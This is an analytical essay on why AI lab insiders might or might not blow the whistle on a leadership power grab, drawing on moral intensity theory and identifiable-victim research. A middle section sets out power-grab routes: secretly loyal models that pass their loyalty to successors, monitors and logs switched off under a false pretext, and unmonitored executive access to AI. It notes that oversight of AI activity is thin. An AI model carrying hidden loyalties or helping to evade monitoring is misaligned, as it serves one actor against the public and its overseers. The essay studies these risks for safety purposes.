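# Diffuse Future Harm and Identifiable Victims as Motives for Insider Disclosure at AI Labs

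## Identifiable victims, diffuse harm and AI lab power grabs

Insider disclosure, usually called whistleblowing, happens when a current or former member of an organisation reveals wrongdoing there to someone who may be able to act on it. Insiders differ in how much they know about who is in danger. A medical laboratory worker who sees a blood test result go out from a machine they know is inaccurate knows that a particular patient is about to get a wrong result. A researcher at an AI company who suspects that colleagues are training a model to obey one executive has no particular victim in mind. If the suspicion is right, the executive might one day use the model to take control of a government, and the harm would fall on the public at large, mostly some time later. The two cases also differ in other ways, so even if the researcher is less likely to speak, as seems natural to suppose, the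 lack of an identifiable victim may not be the only reason.

### Disclosure and protest resignation

Most researchers use the definition of whistleblowing from *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985). Under this definition, present or former members of an organisation are whistleblowers if they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to a person or body, inside or outside the organisation, that may be able to do something about them. The whistleblower must lack the authority to stop the practice alone.

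A practice is "illegitimate", in the sociologist Max Weber's sense used here, when it falls outside the authority that members and society accept the organisation as having. A whistleblower therefore does not have to show that a law was broken. An employee who merely dislikes a policy that is within the firm's rights, and suggests a better one, is not whistleblowing.

A protest resignation means leaving a job and publicly giving an objection as the reason, with or without revealing anything secret. It combines elements of "voice" (objecting) and "exit" (leaving), a contrast Near and Miceli borrow from the economist Albert Hirschman. Someone who quits and writes that they no longer trust the company's leaders has made a real sacrifice, but their letter may contain nothing a regulator can investigate.

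### Schelling's distinction

The modern idea that a nameable victim moves people more than an anonymous one goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling on the value of saving lives. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes his example of a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. Strangers swamp the post office with small change to save her. But when the public hears that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and cause a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, few people donate.

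Schelling was mainly trying to solve a technical problem. Economists had struggled to put a price on lives in studies of public spending. Banzhaf (2013) recounts in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* that Schelling sidestepped this problem by asking what people would pay to reduce a small risk to themselves. Banzhaf uses air pollution as an example. If cleaner air in a city of one million lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000, the policy should save two lives, though nobody can identify the two people.

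Those two are statistical victims, people who will be harmed but whom no one can yet single out. An identifiable victim is a particular person already determined to be the one harmed, whether or not anyone knows their name or face. A technician who sees only a barcode on a tube of blood still knows that a particular person will get the false result.

The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to do more for an identifiable victim than for statistical victims in equal need. The usual example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations. Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* quotes Schelling as writing that a particular person's death invokes "guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", most of which disappears when the death is statistical.

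For insiders, the important word there is probably "responsibility". Schelling's donors were strangers who had no part in the girl's illness and had to give up only money. An insider works for the organisation that is causing the harm, may have helped to cause it, and can stop it only by accusing colleagues and risking a career. Evidence about charity can't tell us whether the effect might be stronger in that position or whether fear of retaliation might outweigh it.

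Statistical victims may not always be faceless, either. Banzhaf describes a 1963 dissertation by Schelling's student Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, who calculated the value of a pilot's life implied by the US Air Force's spending on an ejection capsule for one bomber. The result was at least $1.17 million to $9 million, which seemed high. Carlson suggested that the spending might be good for morale, and also that the commanders making the decision had often been pilots themselves and identified with the men at risk. The commanders knew very well what sort of person would die, even though they didn't know which pilot it would be.

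### What a power grab would look like from inside

An AI lab power grab is an attempt by an AI developer's leaders to use its systems to gain illegitimate control over a state or society. The fullest account of how one might happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It also covers coups by heads of state and generals, and concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

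Rulers need other people, such as soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and civil servants, who can stall. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that would-be autocrats today need an ideology their supporters can accept, because those supporters have ethical standards. An AI workforce could remove this dependence on people. Forethought describes three ways this might happen, and an employee would see something different in each.

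In Forethought's illustration, a lab builds AI systems to replace its senior engineers and designs them to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management refuses because the limits would hurt productivity. The company's leaders end up with a loyal AI workforce that will later carry out orders a human engineer might have refused. The staff have witnessed a disagreement about product design, and months later they may also notice that the lab employs fewer of them.

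A secret loyalty is harder to see. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. An executive could have obedient AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors, including some that eventually ran military equipment. Forethought judged in 2025 that doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it took so much technical work. Automating that work would remove the employees who might otherwise witness it.

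In a scenario of this kind by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chief executive of a fictional lab needs access to some databases and needs certain monitors and logs switched off. He tells a handful of compliant employees on the security and alignment teams that he is running a confidential investigation into spies, and they grant the access. They see only a fragment of the plan, which has an innocent explanation, and everyone else at the company sees nothing.

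Odd behaviour in a model might be no easier to interpret. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. An outsider can't easily check that claim, and many employees probably couldn't either.

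The remaining route is exclusive access. A lab may keep its most capable systems from the public, and from most of its own staff, for good safety reasons, while the chief executive demands unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. An employee might notice an account exempt from logging, or a large block of computing power going to a project that no one will discuss. Forethought imagines someone with this access using it to plan a political campaign, hack military systems or design weapons, without "any human workers who might whistleblow".

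The number of people who could notice a power grab at an AI lab is already changing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents write more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that the share of the company's AI research and development led by AI rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI escaping human control, and they note that humans still make the consequential decisions. But an executive's misuse of AI would pass through the same channels, which people monitor only lightly.

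Much of this might also be lawful. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup, including inserting secret loyalties, may not be technically illegal. An insider would then have to argue that the act was illegitimate in Weber's sense, which is harder to take to a regulator than a falsified test. Companies' own published rules could help. Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, as quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Near and Miceli expect observers to judge a practice wrongful more readily when it conflicts with their organisation's stated values. An employee who saw someone training Claude to drop that refusal could cite the constitution.

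The scenarios differ in who gets hurt and when. In one Forethought scenario, a chief executive facing an antitrust break-up has robots build small drones that "neutralise" key officials. Those officials are particular people, but no one had yet chosen them when an engineer could have raised the alarm. In the AI Futures Project version, the employees grant access in August 2027, the compromised AI spreads through government and the armed forces in late 2028, and the public only gradually realises who is in charge. That story ends in peace and prosperity under one man's control, so its victims might lose their say in how they are governed without suffering bodily injury, though the AI Futures Project says that repression and even genocide are also possible.

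### Five properties of "abstract" harm

People who call such harm abstract can mean at least five things: that it has many victims, that none of them can be singled out, that it lies in the future, that it may never happen, or that it is political rather than physical. Thomas Jones, a scholar of business ethics, grouped several such features under the term "moral intensity". They often occur together, but they don't have to. One poisoned bottle in a warehouse will hurt a single person whom nobody can identify, while an airliner whose engines have just failed has many passengers at risk, all of them identifiable.

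Jenni and Loewenstein similarly separated Schelling's contrast into several differences. They noted that identifiable victims tend to be more vivid, that their harm is usually certain unless someone acts, and that the decision about them comes after the accident. Identifiable victims also make up a large share of the group at risk. If 120 people will probably die in plane crashes this year, they are a tiny share of the millions who fly, but when a crash kills all 120 people aboard a plane, the victims are the entire group at risk. This last difference mattered most in Jenni and Loewenstein's two studies.

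That finding fits poorly with the usual picture of a power grab, because a successful one would harm everyone in the country, including the insider. The share of the group harmed would be as high as possible, even though no single victim would stand out. If insiders respond to that share as the experimental subjects did, the breadth of the harm could be a reason to speak. However, the subjects rated how important it was to deal with various risks, and none of them had to report an employer.

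The chance that someone gets hurt can be very different from the chance that any given person does. Exhaust fumes pose a tiny risk to each of millions of people, which makes some deaths nearly certain. A power grab, by contrast, either succeeds and affects everyone or fails, in which case the public may never learn of it. Guesses within the AI Futures Project team that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over, range from 2% to 20%, and an insider who suspects one particular company has no agreed figure to go on.

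| Harm | Number of victims | Can anyone be singled out in advance? | Delay | Probability | Bodily or political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False blood test | One patient per result | Yes, the patient who gave the sample | Days to months | Substantial, though a doctor may catch the error | Bodily |
| Excess diesel exhaust | A few among millions exposed | No, and seldom afterwards | Often years | Tiny for each person, near certain for the population | Bodily |
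| Unsafe aircraft | Everyone aboard, perhaps hundreds | Not until a flight is in trouble | Unknown; it could be the next flight | Low per flight, higher over the life of a fleet | Bodily |
| AI lab power grab | A whole country or more | No one stands out | Months to years | Disputed | Political first, perhaps bodily later |

The upper three rows cover the corporate scandals that people usually compare with the AI case: Theranos's blood tests, Volkswagen's diesel engines and Boeing's 737 MAX. Not all of them had victims whom insiders could identify. A Volkswagen engineer could no more name a victim than an AI researcher can, because the harm from the exhaust was statistical throughout. But the engineer was dealing with physical harm that was almost certain to happen to someone, and with cars that broke a written emissions limit. The Boeing case changed after the first crash, when the dead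 could be named but the risk to passengers on the next flight was still statistical.

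## What theories of moral judgement predict

Thomas Jones's idea of moral intensity covers most of the differences between a false blood test and a power grab. When he proposed it, business ethicists explained moral behaviour mainly by the stages a person goes through to reach a decision. In *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations* (1991), Jones argued that the features of the issue matter too. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* (Moores, Smith and Limayem, 2018) recounts that the existing models could not account for the difference between releasing a dangerous product and pilfering office supplies.

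Jones kept the psychologist James Rest's four stages, in which a person recognises a moral issue, judges what would be right, forms an intention and then acts. An insider can stop at any stage. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the employees who switch off logs for what they believe is a spy investigation don't recognise a moral issue, so how much they care about the public doesn't affect what they do.

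### Jones's six components

Jones expected six characteristics of an issue to affect every stage.

| Component | What raises moral intensity | Faulty blood test | AI lab power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | More harm in total | One patient gets the wrong diagnosis or treatment | A whole country loses its say in government |
| Social consensus | Wide agreement that the act is wrong | Nearly everyone condemns issuing results known to be false | Nearly everyone condemns a coup, but people disagree about the steps towards one |
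| Probability of effect | The act is likely to happen and to cause harm | The result has already gone out, though a doctor may catch the error | The plan may not exist, and may fail if it does |
| Temporal immediacy | The harm comes soon | Days to months | Months to years |
| Proximity | The decision-maker feels close to the victims | Staff handle the patient's own sample | Mostly strangers, though the insider is one of the victims |
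| Concentration of effect | A given amount of harm falls on fewer people | One person | Millions of people |

The blood test is the more intense issue on five of the six components, and the power grab only on magnitude, which is the total harm to everyone affected. An act that injures 1,000 people has a greater magnitude than one that gives 10 people the same injury. The loss of a country's self-government does far more total harm than any error in one patient's result.

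Three of the other five are debatable, though. Nearly everyone would condemn a chief executive who took over a government, but an insider is more likely to see an account exempt from logging, which colleagues may consider reasonable. The insider, their family and their friends also belong to the public that a power grab would harm, which ought to count as a kind of proximity.

Concentration fits a power grab worst. Jones defined it for a fixed total of harm, so swindling one person out of $100,000 is more concentrated than swindling 100,000 people out of a dollar each. But in a power grab each citizen could lose something serious, so more citizens would mean more harm in total. Concentration is also hard to reconcile with Jenni and Loewenstein's finding about the share of a group harmed, which would make a power grab seem more serious.

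Three decades of research support some components of moral intensity better than others. Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, sorted 125 empirical papers by the effect each component had on each of Rest's stages. Only magnitude and social consensus had a consistent positive association with the stages. Immediacy, concentration and probability had a moderate association, and proximity had a weak one. Consistent associations can still be small, and Kusyk and Schwartz call the overall results equivocal.

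Still, their ranking is fairly encouraging for disclosure of a power grab, because magnitude, the one component that clearly favours it, is one of the two with the best support. The other, social consensus, depends on what the insider thinks they are looking at. Both give an insider reason to speak if they conclude that a coup is under way, but neither does if they see only a change in access permissions.

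The six components do not include identifiability. The harm from the single poisoned bottle in a warehouse is concentrated on one person, but that person is anonymous. The weak results for proximity therefore don't show whether an identifiable victim motivates people.

It also matters whether one component of moral intensity can make up for another. Researchers have typically tested the components one at a time. Moores and colleagues argued that this violates Jones's definition of moral intensity as a single thing, so they combined all six into one index, which proved a strong trigger for moral judgement. If insiders add up the components in a similar way, an enormous magnitude could outweigh low scores on the others, depending on how steeply their sense of magnitude rises with the size of the harm. If they judge seriousness on roughly a seven-point scale, harm to a nation can score only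 a few points higher than harm to one patient.

### Does distance weaken moral judgement?

Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, treats immediacy, probability and proximity as versions of the same thing, closeness. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) describes how something can be remote from a person's here and now in time, in space, socially, or because it is hypothetical. The theory predicts that the more remote something is, the more abstractly people think about it. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

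A power grab is remote in at least three of these ways, because it may come years later, may never come and would mostly affect strangers. The theory's own proponents concluded that people make stronger moral judgements about an act when they think about it abstractly, so an insider who thinks about a power grab this way may still care about it.

Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, argued that moral principles are abstract, so people judging distant acts apply them more readily and pay less attention to excuses. In one experiment they gave Israeli participants stories such as a family eating its dead dog, or a brother and sister having sex once while using contraception. Participants judged the acts more harshly when they imagined them happening next year rather than tomorrow.

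If the same thing happened at an AI lab, an insider picturing a coup years away would think "nobody should seize power" and give little weight to the argument that the chief executive's unmonitored access helps productivity. Distance in time would then make disclosure more likely, provided that harsher judgement leads to action.

Han Gong and Douglas Medin reported the opposite in 2012. According to *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (Žeželj and Jokić, 2014), Gong and Medin put some people in an abstract frame of mind by repeatedly asking why they would look after their health, and others in a concrete one by asking how. The concrete thinkers judged the transgressions more harshly. Gong and Medin then reran the experiment on distance in time with 36 American students, who judged acts nearer in time more harshly.

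Žeželj and Jokić tried to settle the dispute by repeating four of the experiments with students in Belgrade. Delay did not affect how harshly the students judged, either in the Belgrade data alone or when the researchers pooled them with the Israeli and American results (210 people in total). Students did judge acts more harshly from another person's viewpoint than from their own, as Eyal and colleagues had found. But asking "why" made them more lenient than asking "how", as Gong and Medin had found. Construal level theory treats these manipulations as roughly interchangeable, but they produced three different results.

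Žeželj and Jokić suggest that thinking about how an act is carried out may make it more vivid and so more upsetting. If so, an engineer who knows exactly how a colleague would hide a secret loyalty in a model might be angrier about it than someone who has only heard the term, and technical detail could partly make up for the lack of an identifiable victim.

The stories are a poor proxy for a power grab because most of the acts, such as eating a dead pet or cutting up a flag for cleaning rags, offend people without injuring anyone. The experiments also varied how remote the act felt rather than how remote a victim felt.

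Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing the evidence for even the theory's basic claim that distance makes thought more abstract. Calderon and colleagues ran four experiments, one for each kind of distance, in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. For each everyday action, such as locking a door, participants chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and a more abstract one ("securing the house").

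The original experiment on time had 32 participants, and the gap between those imagining next year and those imagining tomorrow was 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect. In the replication it was 0.08, or about a third of an extra abstract choice out of 19. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take nearly 5,000 participants, and the typical earlier experiment had 70. The effects of place and likelihood were even smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the opposite direction to the prediction, which disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the fact that the abstract descriptions sounded more flattering.

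Similarly, when *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reran 20 published studies with larger samples, 19 failed to replicate.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, blames the 78-laboratory result on inattentive participants, bad translations and confusing or weak manipulations. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both found an effect of time. Inattention probably explains little, because the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 after Calderon and colleagues dropped everyone who failed a comprehension question. Calderon and colleagues also found no evidence that the effects varied by language. But they used only one measure of abstraction, so time may have a larger effect on other measures.

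Distance might also make people care less without changing how abstractly they think. The evidence from charity appeals is mixed. Smith (2024), in *From Ethics to Empathy*, combined 235 results from 132 studies and found that appeals worked better when the cause was geographically or socially close to the donor, but also when it was further away in time. Climate change is a better comparison, since much of its harm is also diffuse and in the future. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* found little evidence that making climate change feel closer is enough to get people to act. So delay alone is a doubtful explanation for an insider's silence.

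### A decision rule for disclosure

A simple rule helps to show how concern for victims might combine with everything else an insider has to consider. Suppose that an insider speaks if

q·w·H + m > c

Here q is the chance that speaking prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm, and w is the weight the insider gives to the people harmed, from 0 for none to 1 for full concern. The insider places a value m on acting rightly, whatever the result, and expects a personal loss c from speaking, which includes the risk of losing a career. H, m and c must be in the same units.

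The chance q that a disclosure prevents harm is the chance that the harm would otherwise happen multiplied by the chance that the disclosure would then stop it. An insider who puts these chances at 2% and 5% has a q of 0.001.

The numbers in this table are invented, and the cost of speaking is always 100.

| Case | q | w | H | q·w·H | m | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
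| Blood test, with a particular patient in mind | 0.5 | 1 | 300 | 150 | 20 | 170 | Speaks |
| Power grab, little weight on anonymous victims | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 20 | 70 | Silent |
| Power grab, little weight, ten times the harm | 0.001 | 0.05 | 10,000,000 | 500 | 20 | 520 | Speaks |
| Power grab, little weight, strong principles | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 120 | 170 | Speaks |
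| Power grab, full weight, little hope of success | 0.00005 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 20 | 70 | Silent |

In the second row, the insider stays silent because they give anonymous victims so little weight. With full weight, q·w·H would be 1,000, ten times c. The insider speaks if w is above (c − m)/(q·H), which here is 80/1,000, or 0.08, so a tenth of full weight would be enough but a twentieth would not.

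In the third row, a larger harm makes up for the low weight, but this works only if the weight stays the same as the harm grows. People might care less about each victim as the number of victims rises. Suppose N victims each suffer a harm h, so that H = N·h. If w falls in proportion to 1/N, then w·H stays the same however large N becomes, and the insider is no more troubled by harm to many people than by harm to a few.

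In the fourth row, m alone exceeds the cost. This insider would speak even if q were zero, so neither the number of victims nor their anonymity affects the decision.

There is some evidence that m can be large. Smith also combined 316 results from 53 articles on ethical decisions, and found that people's judgements and intentions generally depended more on whether they thought an act was right in itself than on its consequences. In *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2007) likewise describes research in which people seem to choose on moral grounds that have little to do with the likely results. However, an employee who discloses can lose their career, a risk that people don't take when they only state an intention. Principles can also favour silence, so m could be negative for an employee who feels bound by a confidentiality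 promise or by loyalty to colleagues.

The insider's own exposure to the harm can add little to the motive to disclose, even when the harm is severe. Suppose that an insider would lose 10,000 units by living under a dictatorship and 100 by speaking. With q at 0.001, speaking reduces their expected loss from the dictatorship by only 10 units, so a purely selfish insider would rather let a colleague take the risk. Some employees might expect to do well under the new regime. But being a potential victim could also make the other victims easier to imagine, which would raise w.

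The insider in the last row cares fully about the public but doubts that a disclosure would achieve anything, while the insider in the second row barely cares. Both stay silent, and an outside observer can't tell from the silence which motive is behind it. Delay complicates this further, because a harm that is years away may get less weight but also leaves more time to prevent it.

### Rival predictions

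More than one of these influences could be at work in the same person, and an insider's public explanation may not reveal which mattered most, since a resignation letter is also an attempt to persuade. The explanations do predict different patterns of behaviour:

- If insiders stay silent because no victim moves them, they should report harm to a particular person more often than harm to people whom nobody can single out, even when the two are equally serious, certain and easy to prove.
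- If scale moves insiders, reporting should rise with the number of people at risk, even when all of them are anonymous.
- If principle moves insiders, they should report broken rules and broken promises before anyone gets hurt, and some should speak even though they expect nothing to change.
- If their own exposure moves them, people who would have to live with the consequences should report more often than similar colleagues who would escape them.
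- If insiders stay silent because they expect to fail or to suffer for it, a safer and more effective way to report should make more difference than a victim with a name.

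## Experiments on identified victims and identified wrongdoers

Most of the evidence that a particular victim moves people comes from charity experiments, in which participants decide how much of a few dollars to give away. A handful of small experiments in the early 2000s made the identifiable victim effect famous, but much larger studies since then have not reliably found it. The argument that AI lab staff will stay silent because a power grab has no nameable victim relies largely on the early results.

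### A victim chosen before the gift or after it

Deborah Small and George Loewenstein wanted to test the effect of identifiability by itself. A name or photograph also reveals the victim's sex or age, and a donor may be responding to that instead. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, they gave donors no such details about the recipient and varied only whether the recipient was chosen before or after the gift.

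In one laboratory experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University each started with $10 in tokens, and half then drew a card that took the money away. Each student who kept the $10 could share it with one of the losers, who was identified only by a number. Some givers drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share, and others drew it immediately after. No one learned who their partner was. Givers who drew the number before deciding shared $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it after.

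The other experiment took place at the airport, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh. The researchers paid 234 people $5 to fill in a survey, then gave each a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that helps needy families build homes. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen which one would get the next house or that it would choose later. It never said which family. People gave an average of $2.93 when told the charity had chosen and $2.33 when told it had not.

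These two experiments match the contrast between a faulty blood test and a power grab more closely than the other charity experiments do, because the patient in the blood test case is also anonymous but already determined.

An insider either reports or doesn't, so the share of people who gave anything is a better guide to disclosure than the size of their gifts. In the laboratory, drawing the number first made gifts larger but barely changed the share who gave (85% against 81%). In Pittsburgh, the share rose from 57% to 70%, a difference that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

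Small and Loewenstein couldn't say why the wording mattered. They showed the letters to 42 other students, and those who read that the charity had already decided reported no more sympathy or responsibility for the family than the other students did. But a study that small could easily miss a difference, and these students had no money at stake.

### One child, eight children and three million

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether the effect extends to groups. They told each of 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight. In both cases, saving them required raising a total of 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. Some students learned only about the illness, while others also saw ages, names or photographs.

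Students said they would give an average of 47 shekels for a single child when they had no details about the child, and 84 when they had an age, a name and a photograph. They said they would give about 44 shekels for the group of eight, with or without those details. A name and age without a photograph made no reliable difference, even for a single child.

Kogut and Ritov then used real money, paying 78 students ten shekels each and inviting them to donate to the children's treatment. Students who saw one identified child gave 6.37 shekels on average, and those who saw all eight gave 3.22. The students who saw one child also reported more distress.

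If these results carried over to AI labs, a list of eight officials whom an executive planned to remove would motivate an insider no more than an anonymous group of eight, but a single official identified by name and face might motivate them more.

In the most famous experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), 121 people at a Pennsylvania university each received $5 for completing a survey, along with a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Half of them read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. The other half read statistics, for instance that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave an average of $1.17.

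Those figures come from people who read only the letter. Others first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave an average of $1.36 in response to Rokia's story and $1.26 in response to the statistics, so the lesson reduced gifts to Rokia without noticeably increasing gifts in response to the statistics. In another experiment, with 159 people, putting the statistics next to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

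Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for an identifiable victim and can't create it for statistical ones. An insider deciding whether to risk a career has far longer to think than a study participant deciding how much to donate. If the conclusion is right, an employee who began with one patient in mind could end up no more motivated than a colleague who had only seen an error rate.

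Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that a weakness of the Rokia experiment is that its two letters differed in much more than the number of victims. Rokia's letter had a picture, told a story, concerned only a child and promised that the money would go to her. The other letter had bullet points and no picture, covered adults as well, and didn't explain what a donation would do.

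The promise about the money is an especially awkward difference because people may have given more to Rokia thinking their $5 would achieve something for her, whereas $5 makes little difference to three million hungry children. In terms of the decision rule for insiders, the letter may have raised q, the chance that acting helps, without changing w, the weight on the victim. Someone who knows which patient is about to get a false result may likewise find it easier to see what speaking up would accomplish.

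### Larger studies

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of r = .05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Identifiability accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped.

The effect looked reliable mainly under conditions such as a single victim, a photograph of a child in poverty, a victim who bore little responsibility for their plight, and a request for money. These conditions are typical of charity appeals, but they don't fit a laboratory worker who knows an adult patient only by a barcode. Even if the effect does occur there, it may do little to distinguish disclosures about blood tests from disclosures about a power grab.

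The largest studies Lee and Feeley reviewed found almost no effect. One, with 12,802 participants, found an effect of r = .004. When small studies report sizeable effects and large ones don't, a common reason is publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the collection in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, using methods that correct for this bias. They estimated the effect at r = .002, with an uncertainty interval from 0 to .004. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

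Maier and colleagues also reran the test from *Sympathy and callousness*. In the original experiment with the lesson, identifiability explained about 6% of the variation in donations. In the replication it explained 0.0%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, or an r of about .05. This rules out an effect as large as the original, but does not by itself exclude the small average effect that Lee and Feeley reported. The evidence against even that small average comes mostly from the correction for publication bias, which depends on assumptions about which studies were not published.

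Kogut and Ritov's result also failed to replicate. Their second experiment had used 112 students, and in 2019 another team repeated it with 1,835 Americans and an expanded design. Neither the number of children nor the names and photographs affected how much people said they would give or how much distress or sympathy they felt.

The $5 limit on offers may have hidden an effect of identifiability, because more than a third of participants in one condition offered the full amount. The scale was still sensitive enough to show that participants offered less for identified children described as Russian than for those described as American, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether victims belong to one's own group may therefore matter more than whether they are identifiable, and a power grab at home would mostly hurt an insider's fellow citizens.

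### Feelings that don't change behaviour

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 7,996 participants. In one, people imagined that a kindergarten principal had asked for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Those who saw a photograph of one of the children said they would give $64 on average, and those who saw no photograph said $73, a difference that could be due to chance. Another experiment added a girl's name, her age and a description of her home life, but this didn't raise donations either. When the cause was childhood cancer, a personal letter from parents brought in less than a description of the hospital's work.

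Yet in all three experiments that measured emotion, identification made people feel more. The original theory therefore seems partly right, but the stronger feelings did not lead to larger offers.

This is odd, because people who feel more empathy tend to give more. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026), in *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism*, combined results from 124 papers and nearly 75,000 participants and found a correlation of .25 between empathy and giving, five times Lee and Feeley's average for identifiability. But this correlation could arise because some people are both warm-hearted and generous, in which case increasing someone's empathy might not make them give more.

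Correlational and experimental evidence can differ widely, as the figures for effectiveness show. People who believed their donation would do a lot of good gave considerably more (r = .42). When experimenters tried to change how effective a donation seemed, the effect on giving was only .03 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same problem affects whistleblowers' accounts of their own motives. A former employee may truthfully recall that they couldn't stop thinking about one patient, but they might have spoken up without that feeling. Likewise, an insider who says they stayed silent because speaking up seemed futile might have stayed silent even if they had expected it to help.

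### Is charity a fair test?

In many of the failed tests, people online said how much they would give but didn't have to give any money. Someone who believes in the effect could argue that sympathy matters only when people can give their own money to help a real child.

Field experiments address much of this objection. Lesner and Rasmussen mailed fundraising letters to 25,797 of a charity's previous donors in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (2014). The letter about one identifiable victim did not raise significantly more than the letter about statistical victims. Kogut and Ritov's first two experiments were also hypothetical, although most of the other early experiments used real money.

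Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a review of the field by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam. Bekkers and colleagues concluded that the identifiable victim effect had not held up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. They found that asking people directly for money did hold up, as did telling them their gift was likely to push a campaign over its target.

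Some evidence supports the effect. Smith and van Laer found that appeals for causes close to the donor worked especially well when they focused on a single individual. Meier (2025), in *The Compassion Fade Effect*, found that the number of people in a fundraiser's photograph can influence donors on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Both findings concern how many people an appeal presents, which is separate from whether the victim has already been determined.

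None of the failed replications here repeated Small and Loewenstein's 2003 manipulation. They added or removed names, photographs and stories, or changed the number of victims. The idea that people do more for an anonymous victim once that victim has been chosen therefore still depends heavily on two experiments with a total of 310 people, and neither gave an overwhelming result. Nobody has refuted this version of the effect as directly as the Rokia version, but the results of the related experiments are a good reason to expect a larger test to find a smaller effect.

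The donors also played no part in causing the hunger or the cancer, so the effect could still hold among insiders who are helping to cause the harm.

Giving money may not be the right response to compare with disclosure. Someone who reports a company usually wants a regulator or legislature to step in, which is closer to supporting a policy than to helping a child. Hart and colleagues describe earlier research in which Americans supported welfare programmes more when given statistics about poverty than when given a story about one poor person. In another study, support for climate policy was higher when a news story was about many polar bears than when it was about one.

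Hart and colleagues tested that pattern themselves with 924 Americans, who read appeals about one struggling single mother, five of them, or millions. Support for new laws, willingness to donate and willingness to volunteer did not differ significantly between the individual and the group. A second experiment, with 1,085 people, separated the text from the pictures and also found no significant difference. If that pattern were solid, the lack of a single victim could help an insider to see a power grab as a matter for the authorities.

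### Neglect of numbers

The finding that people are indifferent to the number of victims has replicated better than the finding that they prefer to help a single victim. Kogut and Ritov's student participants offered about as much for one child as for eight, as did the American participants in the 2019 replication. The decision rule gives this result when w falls as fast as the number of victims rises.

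The experiments probably exaggerate how little the number of victims matters. A participant with $5 can't give eight times as much to eight children, and the drug's total cost was the same however many children it would save. Still, large numbers seem to influence people less than they should, which would weaken the one clear advantage a power grab has in Jones's scheme, the magnitude of its harm.

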